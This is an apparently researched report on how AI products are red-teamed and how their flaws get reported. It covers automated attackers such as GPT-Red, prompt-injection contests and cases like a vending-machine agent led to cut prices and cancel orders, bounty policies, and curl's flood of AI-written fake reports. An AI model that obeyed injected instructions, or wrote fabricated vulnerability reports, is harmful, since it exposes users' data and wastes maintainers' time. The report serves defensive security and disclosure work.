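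The evidence that people beat the search is weaker. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the contest and the search shared, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But hundreds of people could try each scenario, whereas the search ran only once. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time, even though most would fail. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect the search would do much better with several independent runs.

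Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the automated search, and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hired one tester at random might therefore have done better with the automated search. With a bounty, the company doesn't need to know in advance which participant will succeed.

The results also don't show that people found different flaws, since two attackers who succeed in the same scenario may have exploited the same weakness. But the researchers noticed that the search produced only variations on published strategies.

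### Automated attackers in 2026

OpenAI has since trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while its target models earned rewards for resisting them. OpenAI then tested it against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

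The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the comparison as one of average success rates. The human figure of 13% is therefore probably not the share of scenarios that at least one person could break, which is the measure on which the crowd scored 100% in the earlier study. Contest participants also divided their time among 13 models, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one. OpenAI made both the attacker and the target and ran the test itself.

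Still, other results support the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without special training or any chance to practise on the target, roughly matched the human average with a single attack. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an attacker at Pennsylvania State University, without OpenAI's resources. It learns a library of strategies and then needs only about ten queries per case. On scenarios from the same contest, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 61.9% of cases. All its reported rates on those scenarios are multiples of 1/21, so the test may have had as few as 21 cases.

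People may still have an advantage in finding new kinds of attack. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a "novel class" of attack, which imitates the target model's own reasoning. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed a very similar technique among the common strategies in the spring 2025 contest. GPT-Red may well have developed it independently, and its version may be more sophisticated. Wallace and colleagues themselves caution that humans might find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

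OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed the human attacks from the late 2025 contest, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and GPT-Red's own success rate in those scenarios fell below 4%. However, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a different benchmark in which attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, in 20.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The tests probably differed in several ways, but a model trained to resist one attacker may be hardly any safer against another. This is a reason to get outside testing even if the outsider uses only software.

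The human attacks also became a fixed test once OpenAI replayed them, so GPT-5.6's perfect score is weak evidence that it would resist new attacks.

Companies can also combine people and software. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before a model reads it. They paid about $20,000 for 144 hours of work by seven experts and also used two automated attackers. Without the defence, fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.5% of cases, whereas the pooled attacks from all the methods succeeded in 97.6%. With the defence, those rates fell to 0.8% and 9.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because the pooled test covered only banking tasks and counted an attack as successful if any attempt on that case worked. But the fixed test showed little of the defence's value, because few of its attacks succeeded even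 without the defence.

### What contests leave out

These success rates are hard to apply to commercial products. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They could retry with immediate feedback, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off filters that would normally protect the models. A real attacker usually knows less and may lose their account after a few attempts.

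In the benchmark figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, retries raised the attack success rate from 3.1% for a single attempt to 20.0% for up to 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate for 15 attempts would have been about 38%. Some cases evidently resist repeated attacks better than others, so a company can't calculate the risk of repeated attempts from the success rate of one attempt.

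In other ways, the contests make a product look safer than it is. The organisers chose where the malicious text would go, so nobody could succeed by finding a new way in, as happened with several of the flaws described earlier. Researchers reached Comet through a calendar invitation, and EchoLeak depended on a Microsoft Teams service that would contact outside addresses, which a simulated mailbox would not have included. The contests also had no login pages or databases to attack, so participants could not have found flaws like those at McDonald's and McKinsey.

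There is some evidence that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a real product. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. This was one small system, and few criminals would have such a good copy.

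None of these studies compared a crowd with a company's internal red team. Nasr and colleagues compared people against a standard attack text and against their own algorithms, whereas a company's staff can read the source code and use both automated and manual methods. GPT-Red is an internal tool, so OpenAI's results, if anything, suggest that staff can find more than a crowd in some kinds of test. The better evidence for outsiders is the browser data and the flaws they found in finished products. Software is improving there too. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a study with Stanford in which AI agents outperformed most human professionals in a live penetration test.

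A company with a limited budget should probably use automated attackers for the channels it already knows. It can then pay people to look for channels, tools and consequences that the automated test leaves out. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) similarly calls manual testing critical for finding new types of attack, while noting that automated methods are becoming more common. When a person finds a new channel, the company can add it to the automated test.

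### Counting causes instead of successes

Contest organisers often report the number of successful attacks or the percentage that succeed. Both depend heavily on who takes part and how they use their attempts. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, compared with 23.8% when the PromptGuard filter screened the incoming text. The difference more likely arose because different people attacked the two versions, or because someone found a working attack and submitted many variations of it, since a filter is unlikely to make a model easier to fool.

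Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but an attacker could get around that by changing a few words. They found 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one person, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks are useful evidence that the technique transfers, but an engineer would not want to read a separate report on each.

The leaderboard for the spring 2025 contest similarly doesn't show whether the leaders used one technique or hundreds. Gray Swan lists several people with 924 breaks each, and its profile of one of them says he tied for first place and ranked fourth by speed. Since 924 is 21 × 44, a break probably meant a successful attack on one model in one scenario. If so, the leaders succeeded in almost every combination of model and scenario.

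A better measure is the number of distinct causes that the company can fix. Suppose an automated tool and a small group of testers both attack the imaginary email assistant, with these invented results.

| Cause | Fix | Tool's successes | Testers' successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can email a new address without asking | Require the user's approval | 990 | 4 |
| Answers can load images from any website | Block outside images | 10 | 3 |
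| A calendar invitation can change mail-forwarding settings | Remove that permission | 0 | 3 |
| The server doesn't check who owns an attachment | Add the check | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **12** |

The tool has 83 times as many successes as the testers, but the testers found twice as many flaws. If the company requires approval for new addresses, the tool's total falls from 1,000 to 10, although three of the four flaws remain. If the company also blocks outside images, the tool's total falls to zero, but anyone who discovers either of the other two flaws can still attack the product.

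Many real tools behave like the one in this example. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most automated attackers aim for as many successes as possible, and few explicitly try to find different kinds of attack. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, attackers trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attack. Training against several models made the attacks more varied.

Prizes can have the same effect on people. Nasr and colleagues gave $200 to whoever found the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which encouraged participants to trim existing attacks. That may be useful for research, but a company running a bounty would usually learn more by paying for the first report of each underlying cause, with a higher reward for more serious harm.

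It can be hard to tell whether two attacks have the same cause. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies, but the same strategy might succeed through several different tools, so attacks that share a strategy may not share a cause. A practical test is to fix one reported flaw and then rerun the other successful attacks enough times to allow for chance. Those that stop working probably had the same cause. This works well when the fix changes a permission or adds a missing check. If the company retrains the model instead, every attack may become somewhat less reliable, and then the test can't separate the causes.

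## What 264 AI companies accept, and who handles the flaws they share

Most of the bounties described so far belong to the largest AI developers, and smaller companies usually offer less. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh, surveyed 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting a flaw. Even a good policy covers only the company's own systems, but many AI products run on another firm's model, and an attack on one model often works on others.

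### The Edinburgh survey

The researchers took their sample from product lists that the market research firm Gartner published for nine AI categories. It includes model developers, application makers and sellers of tools for building applications. It leaves out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, so the results are weak evidence about businesses like McDonald's.

The researchers looked for each company's reporting policy on its website, on the main bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 documents, some of which gave only a contact address. Forty-eight of the companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the AI-related text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and reached a kappa of 0.816, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. One researcher then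 labelled the rest.

The survey covers policies up to August 2025, before Google opened its separate AI programme and OpenAI launched its public bounty for safety problems. It records what companies write in their policies, which may differ from what they do. For example, the policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

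| Best channel offered | Share of the 264 companies |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty | 40% |
| Vulnerability disclosure programme, without payment | 16% |
| Only a contact address or form | 8% |
| None found | 36% |

To report a flaw to one of the 96 companies in the last row, a researcher would have to start by emailing people more or less at random, as Carroll and Curry did with Paradox. Some of these companies may hire penetration testers instead, which the survey couldn't detect. Among model providers, 8% lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science platforms. The researchers suggest that attackers may find those platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot.

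### What the policies accept

The table below shows how often policies put a type of AI flaw in or out of scope. The paper gives inconsistent percentages for some types, so the counts are safer to rely on.

| Flaw, as the policies describe it | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Unauthorised actions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a confidential model) | 9 | 1 |
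| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small for a sample of 264 because most policies don't discuss AI, but they show that companies agree more about consequences than about techniques. No policy excluded access to other people's data, while four excluded prompt injection, which is one way to get that data. A researcher whose injection steals mail is therefore better off describing the theft before the injection.

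Companies gave different reasons for their exclusions. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, seven considered the behaviour expected, and five said researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably, which is the concern behind OpenAI's 50% rule. Two said they couldn't patch such flaws directly.

The exclusions cover much of the harm that people report. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that the researchers linked to companies in the sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, which probably over-represents embarrassing output and under-represents quiet data theft. The researchers recommend that companies at least track these problems through a separate channel, but they don't argue that bounties should cover them.

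Policies have changed quickly. The earliest mention of AI the researchers found was an exclusion that Tripadvisor added in December 2018. Seven companies changed their rules on AI in 2023, and at least 20 did in 2024. The paper dates Asana's acceptance of prompt injection to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another. Both dates look doubtful, since people began to discuss the attack widely only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

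### Three profiles and two price lists

The researchers sorted the companies into three profiles. One of these, proactive, covers the 46 companies that explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mozilla, encourage such reports and describe what qualifies. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, only add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight send AI reports to an unpaid channel. OpenAI was among these eight at the time, which shows how quickly the survey's findings can go out of date.

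The most common profile, shared by 115 companies, is to accept reports without mentioning AI. For 49 of them, the bounty platform that hosts the policy has added AI categories to its reporting form. A researcher can therefore select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the company wants such reports.

The researchers call the other 103 companies restrictive, a label that covers both the 96 without any channel and the seven that explicitly refuse AI reports. The two groups need different remedies. A start-up without a channel may only need to publish an email address, whereas a company that has excluded its chatbot did so deliberately. The totals are also slightly inconsistent, because the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse add up to 53, but the paper reports 48 that mention AI.

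Only 33 bounties published rewards that applied to AI flaws, and 20 of those used the same scale as for conventional flaws. The other 13 set separate rewards for AI flaws. Four of them paid less for AI flaws, and nine paid more than they did for most conventional flaws of similar severity, often because they classed their AI products as core assets. But no company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one. OpenAI's later safety bounty would fit that pattern, since its maximum is much lower.

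### Permission to test

A safe harbour clause appeared in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. If the 18% covers the remaining 120 documents, about 54 of the 264 companies (roughly one in five) promised safe harbour. The difference probably comes from the length of the policies rather than the mention of AI. Companies with longer policies include more of everything, and those that mention AI are also twice as likely to promise a response time.

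A safe harbour written for conventional security may not protect someone who tests a model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared seven developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and found that their terms of service banned much of this work, including jailbreaks. The existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional problems such as unauthorised account access. Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* likewise found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside research.

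One of the two commitments Longpre and colleagues proposed is a legal safe harbour. The company promises not to sue researchers under US laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copyright protections, as long as they follow its disclosure rules. Its terms of service no longer apply to that research, and the company doesn't have the final say on who acted in good faith.

The other commitment, a technical safe harbour, protects the researcher's account. A company can end a project without suing by suspending the account, and researchers knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work lost access repeatedly, and the subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars.

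One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. This is less of a problem for the legal promise, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards and anyone who broke the rules loses the protection. It's more serious for accounts, because companies suspend them to stop misuse while it is happening. Longpre and colleagues offer two solutions. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual but run a transparent appeals process and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised. The second option seems easier to adopt, though a researcher might lose weeks waiting for a decision.

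The evidence that fear deters research comes from informal discussions among the paper's contributors and their colleagues. The contributors acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the rules had already deterred, so the discussions can't show how common the problem is.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard safe harbour that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service, take no legal action over it, and confirm that the research was in good faith if someone else sues. The statement covers tests for an "unintended outcome" as well as for vulnerabilities, so it can protect someone who studies biased answers.

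That is most of the legal commitment that Longpre and colleagues wanted. But the statement is voluntary, and it contains no appeals process for suspended accounts and no rule on who decides what counts as good faith. HackerOne, which benefits commercially when more companies invite testing, has since suggested the framework to the UK government as a possible model.

A company's promise can't bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

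European rules focus more on companies' duties. As adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to have a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, with most duties starting in December 2027. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. The act doesn't require anyone to pay for reports. It generally excludes purely online services, so it applies more clearly to a desktop assistant than to one on a website. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), developers of the most capable models should not retaliate against outside evaluators who act responsibly and follow the disclosure procedure.

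The EU AI Act separately requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, so a flaw that a researcher finds before anyone exploits it wouldn't normally count.

### Mozilla's bounty for other companies' models

The contests described earlier showed that many attacks transfer between models. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, lists 31 public disclosures, and 29 of their titles refer to "Multiple Model" attacks. The list isn't a random sample, but it also suggests that a jailbreak reported to one developer often affects several.

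Mozilla pays for reports of flaws in other companies' widely used models and applications, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The amounts below come from 0DIN's *Program Scope*, which has a separate list for applications.

| Where the flaw is | What the attacker achieves | Listed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Extracts its parameters or architecture | $15,000 |
| Model | Inserts harmful or misleading content into what it reads or writes | $5,000 |
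| Model | Escapes the restricted environment where it runs code | $2,500 |
| Model | Gets past its safety rules (a jailbreak) | $500–$1,000 |
| Model | Extracts its system prompt | $100 |
| Application | Runs commands or code | $5,000–$15,000 |
| Application | Changes data | $2,500–$7,500 |
| Application | Reads private data | $1,000–$5,000 |

0DIN offers $100 for a system prompt but marks that category as not applicable for every model it lists. For applications, it requires an attack that begins with a prompt injection and leads to an unauthorised action. Its list includes Perplexity's Comet browser, so researchers now have another possible buyer for flaws like those Perplexity at first rejected.

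0DIN's terms of October 2026 set general payment limits of $500 for low severity, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. 0DIN initially rates changing data through an application as medium to high, which suggests a limit of $5,000 instead of the $7,500 in the table. To settle such questions before revealing the details of a flaw, a researcher can send 0DIN a short summary. 0DIN replies within three business days and says whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it might pay.

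The rules on duplicates are unusual too. If two researchers report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, they share the reward. For a low-severity flaw, the first person receives the full amount, the second receives half of it, and the third receives 20%. This is kinder than paying only the first, especially since it's hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. But it also gives three friends a reason to report the same low-severity flaw, because together they would collect $850 instead of $500.

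Mozilla can pay for research on another company's model but can't authorise it, so a researcher who breaks that company's terms of service could still lose their account.

### Who gets the details

Once 0DIN has agreed a contract with the researcher, it tries to contact the affected company and provides an overview of the flaw. The company can opt in to receive the full report. If the flaw is in an application, the company then has up to 120 days to fix it before 0DIN publishes. If 0DIN gets no reply after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days.

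0DIN publishes a flaw in a model only when it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. This may be sensible for a jailbreak that works on a dozen products, but a flaw that nobody fixes could stay unpublished indefinitely.

Mozilla sells products based on the reports. Its *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes a scanner that attacks a customer's AI product with a library of tests. The free version launched with 179 tests from the wider community and six from the bounty. The paid version gives access to nearly 500 bounty tests that 0DIN hasn't yet made public. 0DIN also sells a data feed of attacks and SusFactor, a tool that scores incoming prompts for signs of an attack and was trained on thousands of attacks from the bounty.

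There is a good case for this arrangement. A company that builds on someone else's model can't retrain it, but it can test its product against a new attack and add other protections while it waits for a fix. Sales also give Mozilla a reason to pay for reports that the model's developer wouldn't reward.

But Mozilla earns money from the period before publication, and it alone decides when that period ends for model flaws. There is no public evidence that it delays disclosure for this reason. A fixed maximum period, which it already has for applications, would remove most of the suspicion. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of customers who have the attacks. The terms let Mozilla use every submission and don't promise researchers a share of later sales.

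### One report for several companies

0DIN acts as an intermediary, while FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, lets researchers notify several organisations themselves. They designed it after comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. The number of fields in the reporting forms ranged from seven in OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 in one from MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems.

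FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the right authorities and stops, because even sending the evidence could be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this. The answers to the other two questions determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

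The form then produces a report that other software can read. If the reporter names a model, the form lists the developer and relevant coordinating bodies as suggested recipients. The reporter can send the report to any of them from the same page or download it, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, which led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for future work flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, such as from a model to the applications built on it.

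The risk of losing a reward could discourage people from using FLARE-AI. 0DIN wants flaws that are unreported and not public, so someone who first sends the same report to five developers may not get paid. Intermediaries could avoid this by accepting a FLARE-AI report as proof of who found the flaw and when, and still paying that person.

### A flaw in an assistant built on another firm's model

Suppose the email assistant runs on another company's model. A researcher finds an email that makes the assistant forward private messages to a stranger. The researcher doesn't know which model the assistant uses, or whether the flaw is in the model or the assistant.

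The assistant's maker should receive the report first, because its customers are at risk and it controls the mailbox connection. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* recommends that application companies either forward relevant reports to their supplier or name the supplier and point researchers to its policy. Forwarding works better here because the maker can first find out where the fault is. To do that, the maker runs the saved email 30 times in each of four setups, with these invented results.

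| Setup | Messages forwarded |
|---|---|
| The assistant as customers use it | 18 of 30 |
| The same model in a bare test program that can send mail | 16 of 30 |
| A different supplier's model in that test program | 11 of 30 |
| The assistant, with approval required for new addresses | 0 of 30 |

The second row shows that the model is vulnerable even without the assistant's own instructions, so rewriting them probably won't solve the problem. The third row means another supplier needs to know about the flaw. In the last row, the model may still try to send the messages, but ordinary code blocks them until the user agrees.

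The maker should therefore add the approval step without waiting for its supplier. Both suppliers should try to make their models more resistant, which would protect other applications that lack this step. If the bare model had never forwarded a message, the maker would have had to look for the cause in its own software and might have had nothing to pass on.

The maker should ask the researcher before forwarding the report. GitHub's useful rule is to notify the researcher and get the affected third party's promise not to take legal action before sharing technical details with that party. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission.

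Which company receives a report first can also matter. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's policy bars researchers from revealing a vulnerability to third parties or the public without notice from the company. If the supplier had a similar rule and received the report first, the researcher would have to wait for its notice before warning the assistant's maker. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to evaluate a report promptly and fix a confirmed vulnerability "to the extent feasible". That may not help an application company much if its users are losing mail.

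As soon as the maker confirms that the flaw lets attackers steal its customers' mail, it should pay the researcher its usual bounty for a flaw of that severity. If payment depended on which company was at fault, each would have a reason to blame the other. The supplier should pay separately if the weakness in its model is new to it and its bounty covers prompt injection, because the two companies would be fixing different faults. If the supplier refuses, 0DIN might pay for the model flaw, but the researcher may have lost that chance by reporting to the maker first.

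Permission is harder to arrange than payment. As with a penetration test, the maker alone can't authorise attacks on its supplier's model, and HackerOne's standard text includes the same limit for third-party systems. The maker could negotiate permission for bounty testing in its contract with the supplier, then publish what the permission covers.

The maker doesn't know who the supplier's other customers are, so the supplier should warn them. It should do this before it finishes retraining the model, and tell them which kinds of tool need an approval step.

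## curl and the flood of AI-written reports

A bounty only works if someone has time to check the reports. Writing a convincing report used to take enough effort to keep the numbers down, but a language model can now write one in about a minute, whether or not the flaw exists. Newer models also find real flaws in large numbers. The open-source project curl has had to handle both kinds of report, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the experience in detail on his blog.

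curl is a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Stenberg estimates that it has thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to cars. It isn't a generative AI application, but bounties for AI products draw on the same researchers and tools.

### From fake reports to real ones

curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. By the time it closed, researchers had earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. That is a little over $1,100 each, which is cheap for software so many people use.

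The trouble began in late 2024. LWN describes an early report that included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The report named a function that did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by July 2025, about 20% of the year's reports were obvious "AI slop" and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Most of the invalid reports were therefore not obviously AI-written, though he suspected that AI had also misled many of the people who submitted them.

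In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* that some identified real bugs but none was a vulnerability. He ended the bounty on 31 January to remove the incentive for false reports. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026), Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had already led to corrections.

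| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% | Yes |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half | Below 5% | Yes |
| February 2026 | Far fewer | Not given | No |
| March to June 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% in April | No |
| July 2026 | None accepted | – | No |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 of 7 | No |

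The drop in February coincided with a move from HackerOne to GitHub, so Stenberg (2026) wasn't sure in *curl security moves again* how much of it to credit to the end of payments. curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that submissions soon came faster than ever, but that the false ones had nearly disappeared. In May, Stenberg's *The pressure* put the rate at more than one a day, four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reported that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

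Ending the bounty probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same trend. The poll was informal, but these projects didn't all stop paying bounties in January. Better models are a likelier cause. Several bounty platforms date the surge in AI-assisted reports to February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*).

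Money may still have attracted many of the earlier false reports, as Stenberg suspects. But HackerOne's figures for 2025 showed that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had no meaningful increase in reports. He doesn't know why curl fared worse.

### More invalid reports, and more valid ones

Two other programmes closed or paused that spring, for different reasons. In March HackerOne stopped taking submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund to reward people who find flaws in open-source projects. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the programme had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it to people who found flaws and 20% to work on fixing them. HackerOne said AI had made flaws easier to find, so projects now needed more help fixing them.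 The Internet Bug Bounty had paid curl's rewards for years, so curl might have had to stop paying in March anyway. The software project Node.js kept accepting reports but could no longer pay for them, according to iGuRu's *HackerOne stops bug bounty programs due to AI*.

The database company Turso closed its bounty in May because of invalid reports. IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?* quotes its complaint that a false report takes the sender "perhaps a minute" but takes the company hours. Evidently, false reports were still a problem elsewhere when curl stopped seeing them.

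HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* by Rice, who co-founded the company. The valid share stayed at about 25%, which implies roughly 5,000 more valid reports and 15,000 more invalid ones than in March 2025. The share of valid reports rated high or critical rose to 32% from a usual 26% to 28%, so the extra flaws were not all trivial.

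HackerOne's report volume rose another 22% between the second and third quarters, according to Ng. HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, averaged about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times the number in December 2025. Its competitor Immunefi received 136% more reports in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. These figures don't show how many reports were valid, and a platform can also receive more reports because it has signed up more customers.

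Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) gives more direct evidence of AI's role in this. The company, which runs a bounty for flaws in WordPress software, asks researchers whether they used AI. The share who said yes rose from 16% in the first full week of tracking to about 66% by spring 2026. The answer doesn't affect the reward, so researchers have little reason to lie.

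By January 2026, curl had received AI-written reports through HackerOne for more than a year, and HackerOne (2025) had announced over 560 valid reports from autonomous agents. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) therefore can't be literally right when it calls that month the "human-only submission era".

### The cost of checking

If a programme spends an hour on each report and 5% are valid, as at curl in 2025, it spends 20 hours for every valid report. If 25% are valid, as across HackerOne, it spends 4 hours.

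curl's costs were higher, because three or four people examined each report for anywhere from half an hour to three hours each. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per valid flaw at a 5% rate. Some of these people had only about three hours a week for the whole project.

Better reports reduce the time spent finding each flaw but can increase the total work. If every valid flaw takes another ten hours to fix and document, the programme with 5 valid reports needs 150 hours in total, and the one with 25 needs 350. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar problem among its customers, who resolved critical flaws 61% faster but saw their backlog of valid reports grow by 131%.

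An invalid report can still be useful. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's reports described ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. Maintainers want to know about those too, but not necessarily through a private channel that requires an urgent response.

### Ways to reduce the load

The bluntest response would be to ban AI-written reports, as iGuRu says Google did in its bounty for open-source software. At curl, a ban would now exclude almost every report, since Stenberg writes that all of the hundreds from recent months involved AI. He argues that ignoring real flaws because of how someone found them would leave users exposed.

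curl instead closed its reporting channel for July 2026, except to customers with paid support contracts, as announced by Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*. The maintainers feared an avalanche when it reopened. Only seven reports came in the first week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, about the same rate as before. Perhaps few people had saved their findings for August. A company that holds customers' private mail could hardly copy the idea, because it would learn nothing from outsiders for a month while attackers kept looking.

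Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. Public reporting would be riskier for an AI assistant, because anyone could copy a published prompt injection into an email.

**Required reproducers.** A reproducer is a script or file that triggers the flaw. GitHub's *Raising the bar* tells researchers to prepare a working proof of concept before they submit, and Google wants reports to contain little else. Daniel Andrew of the security company Intruder told IT Brew that false reports can't include a good reproducer, and that the flaws this rule excludes are typically less important. But a false report can include a file that looks like a reproducer, so someone has to run it to find out. AI can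 now produce real reproducers with "a prompt or two", as Stenberg puts it, so the rule does little to limit the number of valid reports. The rule may exclude people who notice a problem but can't build an exploit, and flaws that nobody can demonstrate without opening real users' data.

HackerOne now verifies researchers' identities before they can submit to a paid bounty, though its unpaid programmes remain open to all. This should make bans more effective, since Stenberg had complained that banned users created new accounts. But it may deter people with good reasons to use a pseudonym. A check that required an adult's documents would also exclude minors, one of the fastest-growing groups on Bugcrowd. Bugcrowd's chief executive told IT Brew that minors are particularly good at new attacks such as prompt injection, so excluding them might hurt AI companies more than others.

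**Submission limits.** Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) sets a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of a researcher's past reports. Newcomers without a score have to contact the project through Slack. HackerOne has also given customers more control over how many reports their public programmes receive. A simple quota would be a poor filter. If a programme accepts only the first 50 of 200 reports, and they arrive in random order, a report of a critical flaw has only a 25% chance of getting through.

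Charging a fee for each report discourages guesses. The bug bounty for Firedancer, software that helps run the Solana cryptocurrency network, requires researchers to destroy one unit of Solana's currency for each report they want considered for a reward. They lose it even if the report is a duplicate. If the fee is $50 and the reward is $1,000, reporting makes financial sense only for someone with more than a 5% chance of being paid. For a $250 reward, the minimum in OpenAI's safety bounty, the threshold would be 20%. Refunding the fee for valid reports, including duplicates, would be fairer to careful researchers. Stenberg rejected even a small fee because international payments and disputes would create work and some people with real findings would stay away.

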